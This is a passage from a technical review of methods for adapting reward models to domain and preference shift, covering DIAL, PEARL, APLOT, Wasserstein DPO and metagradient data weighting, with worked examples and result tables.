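The value of this regularisation also seems to depend on the underlying language model. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of regularisation on two Llama models, using RewardBench as the unfamiliar data. The regularisation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 72.8% to 71.2%. DIAL's lead over the regularised baseline on Gemma-2b might therefore shrink or disappear on another model.

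Wu and Choudhury did not compare DIAL with other ways of aligning embeddings, such as a domain classifier or covariance matching, so their results support alignment in general more than the Wasserstein critic in particular. A simpler method might have done nearly as well, as covariance matching did in Shen and colleagues' tests on product reviews.

The researchers also do not explain how they chose which checkpoint of each model to report, though they evaluated their models every 1,000 steps and at the end of each pass through the data. If they chose it using labelled target examples, they relied on information that a developer without target labels would not have. The choice could matter because target accuracy can decline during alignment, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' digit tests.

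### Picking the odd one out

Wu and Choudhury also designed a task in which a model can learn the wrong rule and still score perfectly on the source. Each prompt lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and asks which item does not fit. The categories are desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. If the source contains only lists of four fruits and one other item, "choose the item that isn't a fruit" works just as well as the intended rule.

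On lists of snacks, the wrong rule's expected accuracy is slightly below the chance level of 0.2. Suppose the odd item comes equally often from each of the other four categories. In a quarter of the lists it is a fruit, and the rule ranks the correct answer last. In the rest, none of the five items is a fruit, so the rule guesses and is right one time in five. Its expected accuracy is therefore $0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$.

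The source-only models averaged 0.318 over all 20 transfers between categories, so most had learned something more useful than the wrong rule. Three scored below chance, including the one transferred from fruits to snacks, which scored 0.091. DIAL averaged 0.559 and beat the source-only models in all 20 transfers, scoring 0.455 from fruits to snacks. It added only five to seven points between fruits and vegetables, where the source-only models already scored 0.649 and 0.708. Gemma may represent both as fresh produce, in which case a rule learned on one would mostly work on the other.

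The number of correct and incorrect answers the critic sees may explain why alignment helps. Suppose the critic sees one of each for every list, and consider two features that the embeddings could encode.

| Feature of the answer | Share in fruit lists (source) | Share in snack lists (target) |
|---|---|---|
| It is a fruit | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| It does not match the rest of the list | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the embedding encodes whether the answer is a fruit, the domains are easy to tell apart, so the critic measures a gap between them and training pushes the language model to drop that feature. Answers match the rest of the list equally often in both domains, so the model can keep encoding whether they match. This feature also predicts the correct answer, so the preference loss favors keeping it.

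The same reasoning explains the fruit and vegetable counterexample described earlier. Because the two categories swap roles between source and target, half of the answers are fruits in both domains. The critic therefore detects no difference, even though the rule "not a fruit" is always right on the source and always wrong on the target. If the critic were given all five answers to each list, fruits would make up 80% of the source answers and 20% of the target answers, and it could detect the difference. More diverse target data, such as added lists of snacks with an odd sauce, would also help by lowering the share of fruits in the target.

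The same problem could arise in the earlier example of padded answers. If half of the answers in each domain are long, a reward model that relies on length would fit the source labels and keep the critic's estimate of the distance between domains low.

### What the embeddings look like

To see how alignment changes the network's embeddings, Wu and Choudhury plotted those from the Korean legal-advice test with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. Before training, English and Korean texts formed separate clusters, with preferred and rejected answers mixed in each. Source-only training separated the preferred English answers from the rejected ones but left the Korean answers mixed. With DIAL, the two language clusters merged, and the preferred answers in both languages gathered in one area and the rejected ones in another.

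A second set of plots, from a ten-pair test, showed a similar pattern. Source-only training separated the ten labelled pairs but not the full dataset. DIAL clustered the unlabelled responses around the labelled ones, which produced a clearer boundary.

These plots fit the intended explanation and make it less likely that DIAL matched the domains by placing good answers next to bad ones. But t-SNE can exaggerate the separation between groups, and an accuracy of 0.68 in Korean means the model still misranked about a third of the pairs. The plots also come from two settings where DIAL worked well. A plot of the essay test would be more informative, because it could show whether the embeddings failed to align or aligned without improving the ranking.

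### Replications and alternatives since 2025

No independent replication of DIAL seems to have appeared, so the evidence for it is one workshop paper on one 2-billion-parameter model. The idea has not become standard practice either. *SDiaReward* (2026), which concerns a reward model for spoken dialogue, reports that scripted responses got lower absolute scores than other kinds of speech even when they were the correct choice, and suggests domain-invariant alignment as future work. Alignment would probably reduce such offsets, since matching embeddings produce matching scores, but it would also remove a real difference in quality if scripted responses were worse.

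Larger models may need less help with translation than Gemma-2b did. According to *Relic* (2025), earlier studies found that reward models trained on English often transfer to other languages without adaptation, because the underlying models already know those languages. In *Relic*'s own tests, however, reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource Indic languages. To address this, *Relic* puts a few relevant examples in the prompt, which avoids adversarial training but requires a model that can learn from examples. Gemma-2b was poor at this in the CValues test, where its accuracy was only 0.629 with the ten labelled pairs in its prompt.

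Wu and Choudhury call for methods without an adversary, because training a critic against a language model adds complexity and can be unstable. One candidate is a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of vectors directly through the similarities between their members. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this penalty to make a reward model's features independent of a known distraction such as length. It sorts responses into bins by length and penalises differences between the bins' features.

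If the bins were "source" and "target", the penalty would align domains much as DIAL does, but without a critic. It would still have the fruit and vegetable problem, because it also compares distributions without target labels. But used as intended, the penalty could directly remove the rule "not a fruit" if the developer knew to name fruit as the distraction.

In related work, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses similarity measures designed to ignore several shortcuts at once. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the embedding into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not, to try to separate shortcuts from useful information. On mathematical answers, its reward model's average reward had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across length groups, while other reward models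 gave noticeably lower scores to longer answers. None of this work tests transfer to a new language or task, but it addresses the same weakness as the odd-one-out experiment.

Another option is to reweight the source examples instead of changing their embeddings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this for the shift that occurs as the language model changes during reinforcement learning, a setting in which Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL. It retrains the reward model with more weight on responses that the current language model is likely to produce. This requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, and it works only where old and new responses overlap. Alignment has a clear advantage in transfer from English to Korean, because reweighting English answers cannot supply Korean ones.

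### Learning from unlabelled target text

The target text loss barely helped the methods compared with DIAL, but target text can be useful in other ways. Wang and colleagues' reward model, GRAM, first learns to generate two responses to each prompt by training on response pairs without preference labels. It then learns from labelled pairs to predict which of two responses is better. To test the effect of domain, the researchers trained versions on 100,000 unlabelled pairs from different sources and fine-tuned each on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries.

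| Unlabelled data used first | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
| General pairs including summaries | 71.6% |
| Only pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Most of the gain came from general pairs, which contain no text from the target domain. They added 10.9 points, and replacing them with pairs of summaries added another 7.3. The result is encouraging for a developer with plenty of target responses, but it is not directly comparable with DIAL's because every version also learned from 5,000 target labels.

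A reward model can also generate the missing labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes one that labels new pairs and then trains on those labels. This can reinforce the model's mistakes, so the method filters out labels and explanations that look unreliable.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, took the labels from a stronger model instead. They had labelled source data and unlabelled target data, as DIAL does, and adapted language models from Reddit summaries to news summaries. The stronger model wrote a new summary of each article, which they marked as preferred over the original reference. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and used it for reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

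An AI judge preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written references 80.19% of the time, compared with 58.78% when both the initial fine-tuning and the reward model used only Reddit data. Part of this gain could come from the teacher's general quality rather than the target articles. To check, the researchers also created teacher-labelled pairs for the Reddit posts and trained language models on each set with DPO. The win rate on news was 62.88% with the Reddit pairs and 78.50% with the news pairs, so the domain of the text made a large difference.

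These gains are much bigger than DIAL's, but DIAL transfers human preferences from the source domain, while Karouzos and colleagues' target labels are based only on the assumption that the teacher's summary is better than the reference. A reward model could fit those labels by recognising the teacher's style. The language models trained with DPO showed signs of this. About 10% of their news summaries followed the same template, which opened by stating what the article discusses, compared with about 0.2% of the human references. The AI judge did not penalise the repetition because each summary was fluent on its own.

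## Experiments that use optimal transport in other ways

DIAL uses optimal transport to make source and target embeddings alike. Researchers have also used optimal transport to transfer preference labels from one task to another, to decide how far apart two scores should be, and to prepare a model for data that differ from its training set.

### Moving labels from one task to another

In robotics, people usually compare trajectories, which are recordings of a robot's states and actions. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) used labelled trajectories from one task, such as pressing a button, to label trajectories from another, such as opening a window. They then trained a reward model on the transferred labels, so the method needs recordings of the target task but no labels for them.

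The ordinary Wasserstein distance requires a distance between every source trajectory and every target trajectory. No such distance may exist if the two tasks describe the robot's state with different numbers of coordinates. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by comparing distances within the source task to distances within the target task. If $T_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from source trajectory $x_i$ to target trajectory $y_j$, the best plan $T$ minimises

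$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\, T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

where $d_s$ and $d_t$ measure distance within the source and target tasks. The cost is low if trajectories that are close together in the source go to trajectories that are close together in the target.

The plan then turns source preferences into target labels. Let $z(x_i,x_{i'})$ be 1 if $x_{i'}$ is the better trajectory and 0 if $x_i$ is. A target pair's label is a sum of source labels, weighted by how strongly the plan matches the two pairs:

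$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'\neq i} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\; z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

PEARL rescales these sums to run from 0 to 1 and rounds them at 0.5.

Suppose each task has two trajectories, each holding half the mass. The source trajectories, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 4 apart, and $x_1$ is better. The target trajectories are 3 apart.

| Plan | Cost | $z(y_1,y_2)$ | $z(y_2,y_1)$ | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
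| $x_1$ to $y_1$, $x_2$ to $y_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | $y_1$ is better |
| $x_1$ to $y_2$, $x_2$ to $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | $y_2$ is better |
| Everything split evenly | 6.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | None |

In both one-to-one plans, the distances differ by 1, and the sum counts this difference once in each order, with a weight of ¼ each time. Both plans therefore give the same sum but opposite labels, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance can't determine which target trajectory is better when each task has two equally weighted trajectories.

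Using four trajectories from each task can break the tie between the two matchings. For most of their tasks, Liu and colleagues took two source trajectories from a policy that solves the task and two from a policy that acts at random. They sorted the target trajectories into two clusters and drew two from each. Suppose that in both tasks the two successes are 1 apart, the two failures are 3 apart, and every success is 5 away from every failure. Matching successes with successes has a transport cost of 0, while matching successes with failures has a cost of 1, so the optimal plan matches the groups correctly.

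This works only because successes resemble each other more than failures do. If the failures in the target task were nearly identical, for example because the arm never moved, the optimal plan could label them as better. The plan in the example also can't rank the two successes, because swapping them gives an equally good plan.

### Rewards with uncertainty

Since some transferred labels are wrong, Liu and colleagues modelled each reward as a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs a mean $\hat r$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss has a term for the means and a term for randomly sampled rewards:

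$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\hat r) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\hat r + s\,\varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

A further penalty stops the standard deviation from shrinking to zero.

The sampling reduces the influence of a label that contradicts the rest of the data. Suppose the model scores one trajectory 3 points above another. Under the usual loss, the gradient with respect to this difference has a magnitude of 0.05 for a label that agrees with the ranking and 0.95 for a label that contradicts it. If the sampled difference has a standard deviation of 3, the average magnitudes are about 0.20 and 0.80. Four correct labels can then offset one wrong label, compared with about twenty under the usual loss. However, the sampled term had a weight of only 0.1 for all but one pair of tasks, so this effect may explain only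 part of the benefit.

### How well the transferred labels worked

The experiments used simulated robot arms from two benchmarks, Meta-World and Robomimic. The target tasks included pushing a ball into a hole ("Sweep Into") and moving a can between containers. The researchers computed the source labels from four trajectories per task, using the task's true reward instead of asking people. They then trained a reward model and used it to train a policy on recorded data. The table gives the accuracy of the transferred labels and the policy's success rate, both in percent. Success rates are averages over five runs.

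| Source | Target | Label accuracy | Success: true target labels | Success: transferred labels | Success: transferred labels and Gaussian rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | Window Open | 87.0 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Button Press | Door Close | 78.0 | 94.8 | 59.6 | 78.4 |
| Button Press | Drawer Open | 76.6 | 96.6 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Button Press | Sweep Into | 69.5 | 86.0 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
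| Faucet Close | Window Open | 87.0 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Faucet Close | Door Close | 72.0 | 94.8 | 72.8 | 86.4 |
| Faucet Close | Drawer Open | 77.0 | 96.6 | 79.2 | 90.8 |
| Faucet Close | Sweep Into | 68.4 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| Square | Can | 70.0 | 35.6 | 32.8 | 34.8 |
| Square | Lift | 63.2 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 74.4 |
| Average | | 74.9 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.1 |

About a quarter of the labels PEARL transferred were wrong, but policies trained with Gaussian rewards still reached 93% of the success rate achieved with true target labels. On the eight Meta-World transfers, PEARL's labels gave a success rate of 76.5%, compared with 38.1% for labels based on simple similarity between source and target trajectories, with the same type of reward model. The structure within each task therefore seems to contain useful information that direct similarity misses.

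Success rates are an indirect test of a reward model. On Lift, labels that were 63.2% accurate led to a higher success rate than true labels, although both results varied by around 20 points between runs. The recorded data include good attempts, so a policy might learn something useful even with a poor reward. The comparison has no control run with random labels to show how much. Models trained on the true labels also used ordinary rewards rather than Gaussian ones, so the 93% figure combines the loss from transferring labels with the benefit of Gaussian rewards.

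Across the ten transfers, label accuracy fell as the tasks became less alike, with a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and the distance between the tasks in a learned representation. Liu and colleagues report weaker performance when the tasks differ greatly, such as between simulated walking robots, and say that the method is not suited to high-dimensional inputs or to tasks with completely different state and action spaces.

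Language data would add another difficulty. A preference dataset often has only two responses per prompt, and with only two, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance can't distinguish between opposite labels. Matching all the responses in two domains at once would avoid this problem, but the distances between responses would probably depend more on topic than on quality.

### Using transport to set margins

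Optimal transport can also compare good and bad responses within a single domain. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, used it to add a margin $\mu_i$ to the Bradley-Terry loss for each preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-) - \mu_i\big)$$

A margin makes the model keep learning from a pair it already ranks correctly. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, a margin of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.55 and the strength of the update from 0.31 to 0.43. APLOT aims to give larger margins to pairs that are hard to tell apart, so that training focuses on them and does not overfit the easy ones.

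For each batch, APLOT computes a transport plan from the chosen responses to the rejected ones. The cost of matching chosen response $i$ with rejected response $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \gamma\, S_{ij} + (1-\gamma)\big(1-\sigma(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_j,y_j^-))\big)$$

$S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the network's final hidden states for the two texts, and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. The cost is high when the texts are similar and the model gives them nearly equal scores. The margin for pair $i$ is the cost of moving its chosen response under the optimal transport plan $T$, $\mu_i = \sum_j T_{ij}C_{ij}$.

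This definition has an odd consequence, which a batch of two pairs can illustrate. The hard pair has similar answers that score 1.0 and 0.8, and the easy pair has very different answers that score 2.0 and 0. The similarity is 0.9 within the hard pair, 0.3 within the easy pair and 0.1 between answers from different pairs.

| | Rejected answer, hard pair | Rejected answer, easy pair |
|---|---|---|
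| Chosen answer, hard pair | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Chosen answer, easy pair | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The costs within the pairs, 0.68 and 0.21, reflect their difficulty well. But a transport plan minimises total cost, so it mostly matches each chosen answer with the rejected answer from the other pair. APLOT adds an entropy term that spreads the mass slightly. With that term, and with the mass rescaled to 1 per answer, the margins are about 0.22 for the hard pair and 0.17 for the easy one, a much smaller difference than the one between the costs.

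The size of the margins is also unclear. Li and colleagues give each response in a set of $N$ a mass of $1/N$. No margin in a batch of 128 could then exceed 0.008, which would hardly change the loss, so their code may scale the margins differently.

### Accuracy with transport margins

Li and colleagues repeated the 40,000-pair version of Yang and colleagues' regularisation experiment and took the results for the other methods from the original experiment. All accuracies are percentages.

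| Training | Unified-Feedback (home) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 74.1 |

APLOT improved on standard training by 5.0 points in-domain and by 6.1 to 11.0 points on the other datasets. A fixed margin helped much less, so varying the margin from pair to pair seems to matter. APLOT's advantage was smaller with a stronger model and more carefully selected data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with APLOT on the Skywork pairs scored 92.1% on RewardBench, compared with 91.8% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 92.5% for Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training the Skywork model further with APLOT raised its score to 94.4%.

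The method also worked well with noisy labels. When trained on 20,000 Skywork pairs with 20% of the labels corrupted, APLOT averaged 76.2% over Unified-Feedback, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, compared with 72.4% for standard training and 75.2% for the best alternative.

The transport step may contribute little to these gains. A simpler version, which adds up the costs in each row of the matrix without computing a transport plan, also clearly outperformed the older methods in a test of learning speed, though APLOT did somewhat better.

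APLOT uses no data from the target domain. Both sets of responses in its transport problem come from the labelled source pairs, so the method is a form of regularisation, like the text loss. It can make a reward model more robust in general but can't adapt it to Korean legal advice.

### Training for the worst nearby data

A developer who has no target data can also train for a range of possible targets. This approach, distributionally robust optimisation, imagines an adversary who may change the training distribution within a set distance, and it minimises the loss on the adversary's worst choice. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied it to DPO with a Wasserstein distance:

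$$\min_\theta\; \max_{P:\; W_p(P,\,P_o)\le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $P_o$ is the distribution of the training data, $\rho$ is the allowed distance, and $\ell$ is the DPO loss on an example $z$, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label. The result is a language model rather than a separate reward model.

Searching through every nearby distribution is impractical, so Xu and colleagues used an approximation from optimisation theory. When $p$ is 2 and $\rho$ is small, the problem is nearly the same as minimising

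$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta) + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \lVert\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla_z\ell$ measures how quickly the loss changes as the example moves. Suppose two examples have gradients of length 1 and 7, and the adversary may move them by a root-mean-square distance of 0.1. The adversary does the most harm by moving them 0.02 and 0.14, in proportion to their gradients. The losses then rise by 0.02 and 0.98, an average of 0.5. The formula gives the same answer, since the root-mean-square gradient is 5 and $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

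In practice, the researchers dropped the square root because averages over small batches were too noisy. They also calculated the gradient at the network's embedding layer, since tokens are whole numbers and can't be changed slightly. Labels have no gradient, because each is a choice between two responses. The penalty therefore protects against small changes in the text but not against annotators reversing their choice, which matters because the method was motivated by preference shift.

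The approximation also assumes that $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows, so with 100 times more data, the allowed distance is a tenth as large. This suits random variation between samples better than a shift to another language, which doesn't get smaller when the developer collects more English data.

### Results of Wasserstein DPO

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with ordinary DPO and with Wasserstein DPO on artificial preferences based mostly on how much fear a text expressed, then tested both models as the preferences shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse, while Wasserstein DPO stayed stable. In another experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of ArmoRM's quality scores and tested it on five scores, three of which they hadn't used for training. Wasserstein DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all five.

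These are preference shifts, although the penalty does not model label changes. It may have helped by keeping the language model from following the training preferences too closely, which is useful when the standard moves away from them.

On a general leaderboard, Wasserstein DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions from 0.55 to 0.62 but lowered its mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.06. A variant based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence scored 0.74 and 0.19. That variant gives more weight to training examples with a high loss, which takes less computation than calculating two sets of gradients, as Wasserstein DPO does. Because of the computation required, the researchers tested only this variant at 8 billion parameters.

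Robustness also weakens the statistical guarantee. For a simplified class of models, the proven bound on Wasserstein DPO's parameter error shrinks with $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, rather than 4 times as much. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

### What would carry over to a reward model

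Adding the same gradient penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss would favour reward models whose scores change slowly as the text changes. That is close to lowering $K$, the Lipschitz constant in Wu and Choudhury's error bound. DIAL is designed to reduce the other factor in the bound, the Wasserstein distance, so a developer could use both methods. But the penalty would reduce the slope only near the training examples, and the bound requires a low slope everywhere.

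In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) train a separate reward model robustly, using the total variation distance instead of the Wasserstein distance. An adversary reweights the pairs in each batch to raise the loss, within a limit set by the total variation distance. If four pairs have losses of 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 and 1.17, and the adversary may move a quarter of the weight, the last pair's weight doubles and one of the others drops to zero. The average loss rises from 0.57 to 0.77. They trained on Unified-Feedback and report higher average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, with a marked improvement in reasoning. Unlike this adversary, a Wasserstein adversary can also move examples to places where the dataset has none.

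Researchers disagree about which part of the data the adversary should control. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues for letting the adversary change only the preferences, because more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses but not the noise in human judgement. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) instead set separate limits on changes to the mix of groups, the prompts and the preferences.

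The limit on preferences shows how far this kind of protection can go. If the adversary may flip each label with a probability of up to $\rho$, the worst-case loss for a score difference $m$ is

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\,\max(0,m)$$

For $\rho = 0.2$, this loss is lowest at a difference of 1.39, where the model gives the chosen response a probability of 80%. Training doesn't push that probability higher, even if every label agrees. At $\rho = 0.5$ or above, the best difference is 0, and the model gives each response a probability of 50%. The extra term can make a reward model less certain but never reverses its ranking. In the tutoring example, where customers want the opposite of what students want, robust training on the students' labels would therefore at best produce a model that predicts customers' preferences no better than chance.

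### Data requirements and shifts covered

| Method | What the developer needs | What transport compares | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | Distances within the source and within the target | Input shift, if good and bad examples form similar patterns in both domains |
| APLOT | Labelled source data | Chosen and rejected source responses | No particular shift, though it improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets |
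| Wasserstein DPO | Labelled source data and a choice of $\rho$ | The training data and nearby distributions | Small input shifts by design, and some artificial preference shifts in tests |

For a developer with English preferences and unlabelled Korean text, PEARL is the only one of these methods that would use the Korean text, but its evidence comes from simulated robots. APLOT has the most direct evidence for language reward models and needs no target data, which makes it the easiest to try. Wasserstein DPO would first have to be adapted to work with a separate reward model, and the developer would need some idea of how far the target might be from the source to choose $\rho$. A few labelled target pairs would help with this.

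## Experiments with a small labelled target set

A small labelled target set can help correct a preference shift, which unlabelled text cannot. It is rarely large enough to train a good reward model from scratch, so developers combine it with a much larger source dataset.

### How target labels set data weights

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used target labels to decide how much each source pair should count in training. Let $v_i$ be the weight of source pair $z_i$, and let $\ell$ be the Bradley-Terry loss. Training on the weighted loss $\sum_i v_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$ produces a reward model with parameters $\theta(v)$. The aim is to find the weights that minimise this model's average loss on the $n'$ labelled target pairs $z'_j$:

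$$\min_{v\ge 0}\;\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j=1}^{n'}\ell\big(z'_j;\,\theta(v)\big)$$

The search works as follows:

1. Give every source pair a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted loss.
3. Measure the trained model's loss on the target pairs.
4. Differentiate that loss back through the training steps, to find how a small increase in each weight would have changed it. This derivative is the metagradient.
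5. Lower the weights that increased the target loss and raise those that reduced it. Set any negative weight to zero.
6. Train again with the new weights, and repeat.

Differentiating backwards in step 4 gives all the derivatives together, whereas changing one weight at a time and retraining would take as many training runs as there are source pairs. In most of their experiments, Driss and colleagues also save time by updating the weights several times within each run.

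The earlier tutoring example shows what the updates do. Suppose half of the source pairs come from the tutoring site and half from the customer-service desk, and the target is customer service. The longer answer wins in half of the pooled pairs. If those pairs have weight $a$ and the pairs that the shorter answer won have weight $b$, the reward model's weight on length is $w = \ln(a/b)$.

When the weights $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $w$ is 0 and the target loss is 0.69. The derivative of the loss is 0.3 with respect to $a$ and −0.3 with respect to $b$, so a gradient descent step of size 1 changes $a$ to 0.7 and $b$ to 1.3. This changes $w$ to −0.62, lowers the target loss to 0.55 and raises target accuracy from 50% to 80%. The updates stop when $b$ is four times $a$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.50.

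The method doesn't require information about which domain a pair came from. A tutoring pair in which the shorter answer won gains as much weight as a customer-service pair with the same result. But weights can't be negative, so the method can remove a label's influence but not reverse the label. If the pool held only pairs in which the longer answer won, no choice of weights would produce a model that scores shorter answers higher.

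### Predicting a weight from an embedding

A separate weight for each pair is useless for pairs that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also trained a rule that predicts the weight. A fixed embedding model turns the prompt and each of the two responses into 1,536 numbers, which gives a vector $\phi(z)$ of 4,608 numbers per pair. The weight is

$$v(z) = \ln\big(1+e^{\,\mathbf{a}\cdot\phi(z)+b}\big)$$

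The rule has 4,609 parameters: the 4,608 numbers in $\mathbf{a}$ and the constant $b$. The logarithm keeps the weight positive. Exponents of −2, 0 and 2 give weights of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. The metagradient now adjusts $\mathbf{a}$ and $b$ instead of the individual weights.

The rule adds up separate contributions from the prompt and the responses, so it can easily learn to favour mathematical prompts but is less suited to judging whether a particular answer solves a particular problem. Even so, with a pool of 45,000 pairs, it gave about the same test losses as separate weights while using a tenth as many parameters.

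The rule also carried over to larger models and new data. The researchers learned weights with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters, then used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Weighted training gave a lower loss than unweighted training at every size. A rule learned on the 45,000-pair pool also gave a lower loss when applied to a pool about three times as large. In these transfer tests, the pool also contained 5,000 pairs from the target domain, which could be given more weight, so a pool without such pairs would be a harder test.

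### From chatbot votes to science and mathematics

The main source dataset contains 155,577 preferences from Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots. The STEM target consists of mathematics, science and coding pairs. Qualified annotators labelled some of these pairs, and others were labelled by mathematical correctness, so both the text and the standard for judging it may differ from Arena's. The researchers used 6,796 STEM pairs to learn the weights, 100 to decide when to stop training, and another 6,796 for the final test.

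Unweighted training gave a test loss of 0.6631, not far below the 0.693 of a model that scores both responses in every pair equally. Learned weights reduced it to 0.5572. Driss and colleagues report most of their results as losses, which are difficult to translate into accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on 70% of the pairs where it gives its preferred response a 70% probability, a loss of 0.6631 is compatible with an accuracy between 52% and 62%, and a loss of 0.5572 with one between 60% and 75%. The weights therefore probably improved the ranking, but some of the drop in loss could come from better calibration, since the unweighted model may have been overconfident on unfamiliar pairs.

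In a separate run, the researchers compared data weights with three methods that estimate how much each source pair helps on the target and keep only the best pairs. Data weights reached a loss of 0.578 using the whole pool.

| Selection method | Loss, keeping 90% of pairs | Loss, keeping 10% of pairs | Shorter answer preferred, among the 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |
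| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |

Strict selection made the reward models much worse than guessing. People preferred the shorter answer in 40.3% of pairs in the full pool, and in twice that share of the pairs TracIn selected. A model trained on such a selection could learn to favour shorter answers and then confidently misrank pairs in which the longer answer is better. This would explain the high losses, but the researchers did not test whether the models relied on length.

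Data weights beat the best selection method on all four source pools, by 0.025 to 0.041. The selection results are single runs, so the smaller differences are less certain. Learning weights takes several complete training runs. Even with a small reward model, it took 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss of 0.635 on a pool of 77,000 pairs.

The target labels could also serve directly as training data. With a source pool of 33,000 pairs, the lowest test losses came from using 250 STEM pairs to set the weights and training on the rest. None of these tests measured how much adapting to STEM worsened results on ordinary Arena pairs, which would matter to a developer who needs one model for both.

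### Bots, synthetic labels and rankings

The second target, called Expert, contains demanding prompts from Arena's own data. Its text and voters are similar to the source's, so the weights mainly serve to remove unhelpful pairs. When Driss and colleagues added 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as bot activity or deliberate manipulation, the weights of those pairs fell during the search. In almost all cases, weighting reversed the increase in test loss that the added pairs caused.

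The researchers used the same target to test synthetic labels. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose the better answer in each Arena pair, and it agreed with the human voter 68% of the time. Without weights, adding 110,000 pairs with Gemini's labels to 45,000 with human labels gave a worse model than the human labels alone, but with weights the mixture gave the best model. The voters' choices are noisy too, so some of the disagreements may be the voters' mistakes.

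Searching for a separate weight for each source pair can overfit the target set. With all 155,577 source pairs and 3,000 Expert pairs, there are about 52 weights for every target label. The first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones lowered only the loss on the target pairs used in the search. A developer needs labelled pairs held out from the search to notice this and stop.

The target objective does not have to be the Bradley-Terry loss. It was also used to rank language models by the average score that a reward model gives their responses, and the result was compared with a ranking based on human votes.

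| Training loss | Data weights chosen to improve | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No weights | 0.541 |
| Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry loss on the target | 0.565 |
| Bradley-Terry | Ranking of language models | 0.625 |
| Ranking of language models | No weights | 0.325 |

Training directly on the ranking worked poorly, probably because one ranking contains little information about individual responses. Across nine other splits of the language models, the median correlation rose from 0.83 without weights to 0.95 with weights chosen for the ranking. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee good pairwise accuracy, because errors on individual responses can cancel out in each language model's average.

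Four of the seven authors work at Arena, which supplied the main source data, the flagged bots and the Expert target. The STEM pairs come from elsewhere, so the STEM experiment is better evidence for adaptation to an outside domain. The paper appeared in October 2026, so there has been little time for independent tests.

### Three theorems about an ideal selector

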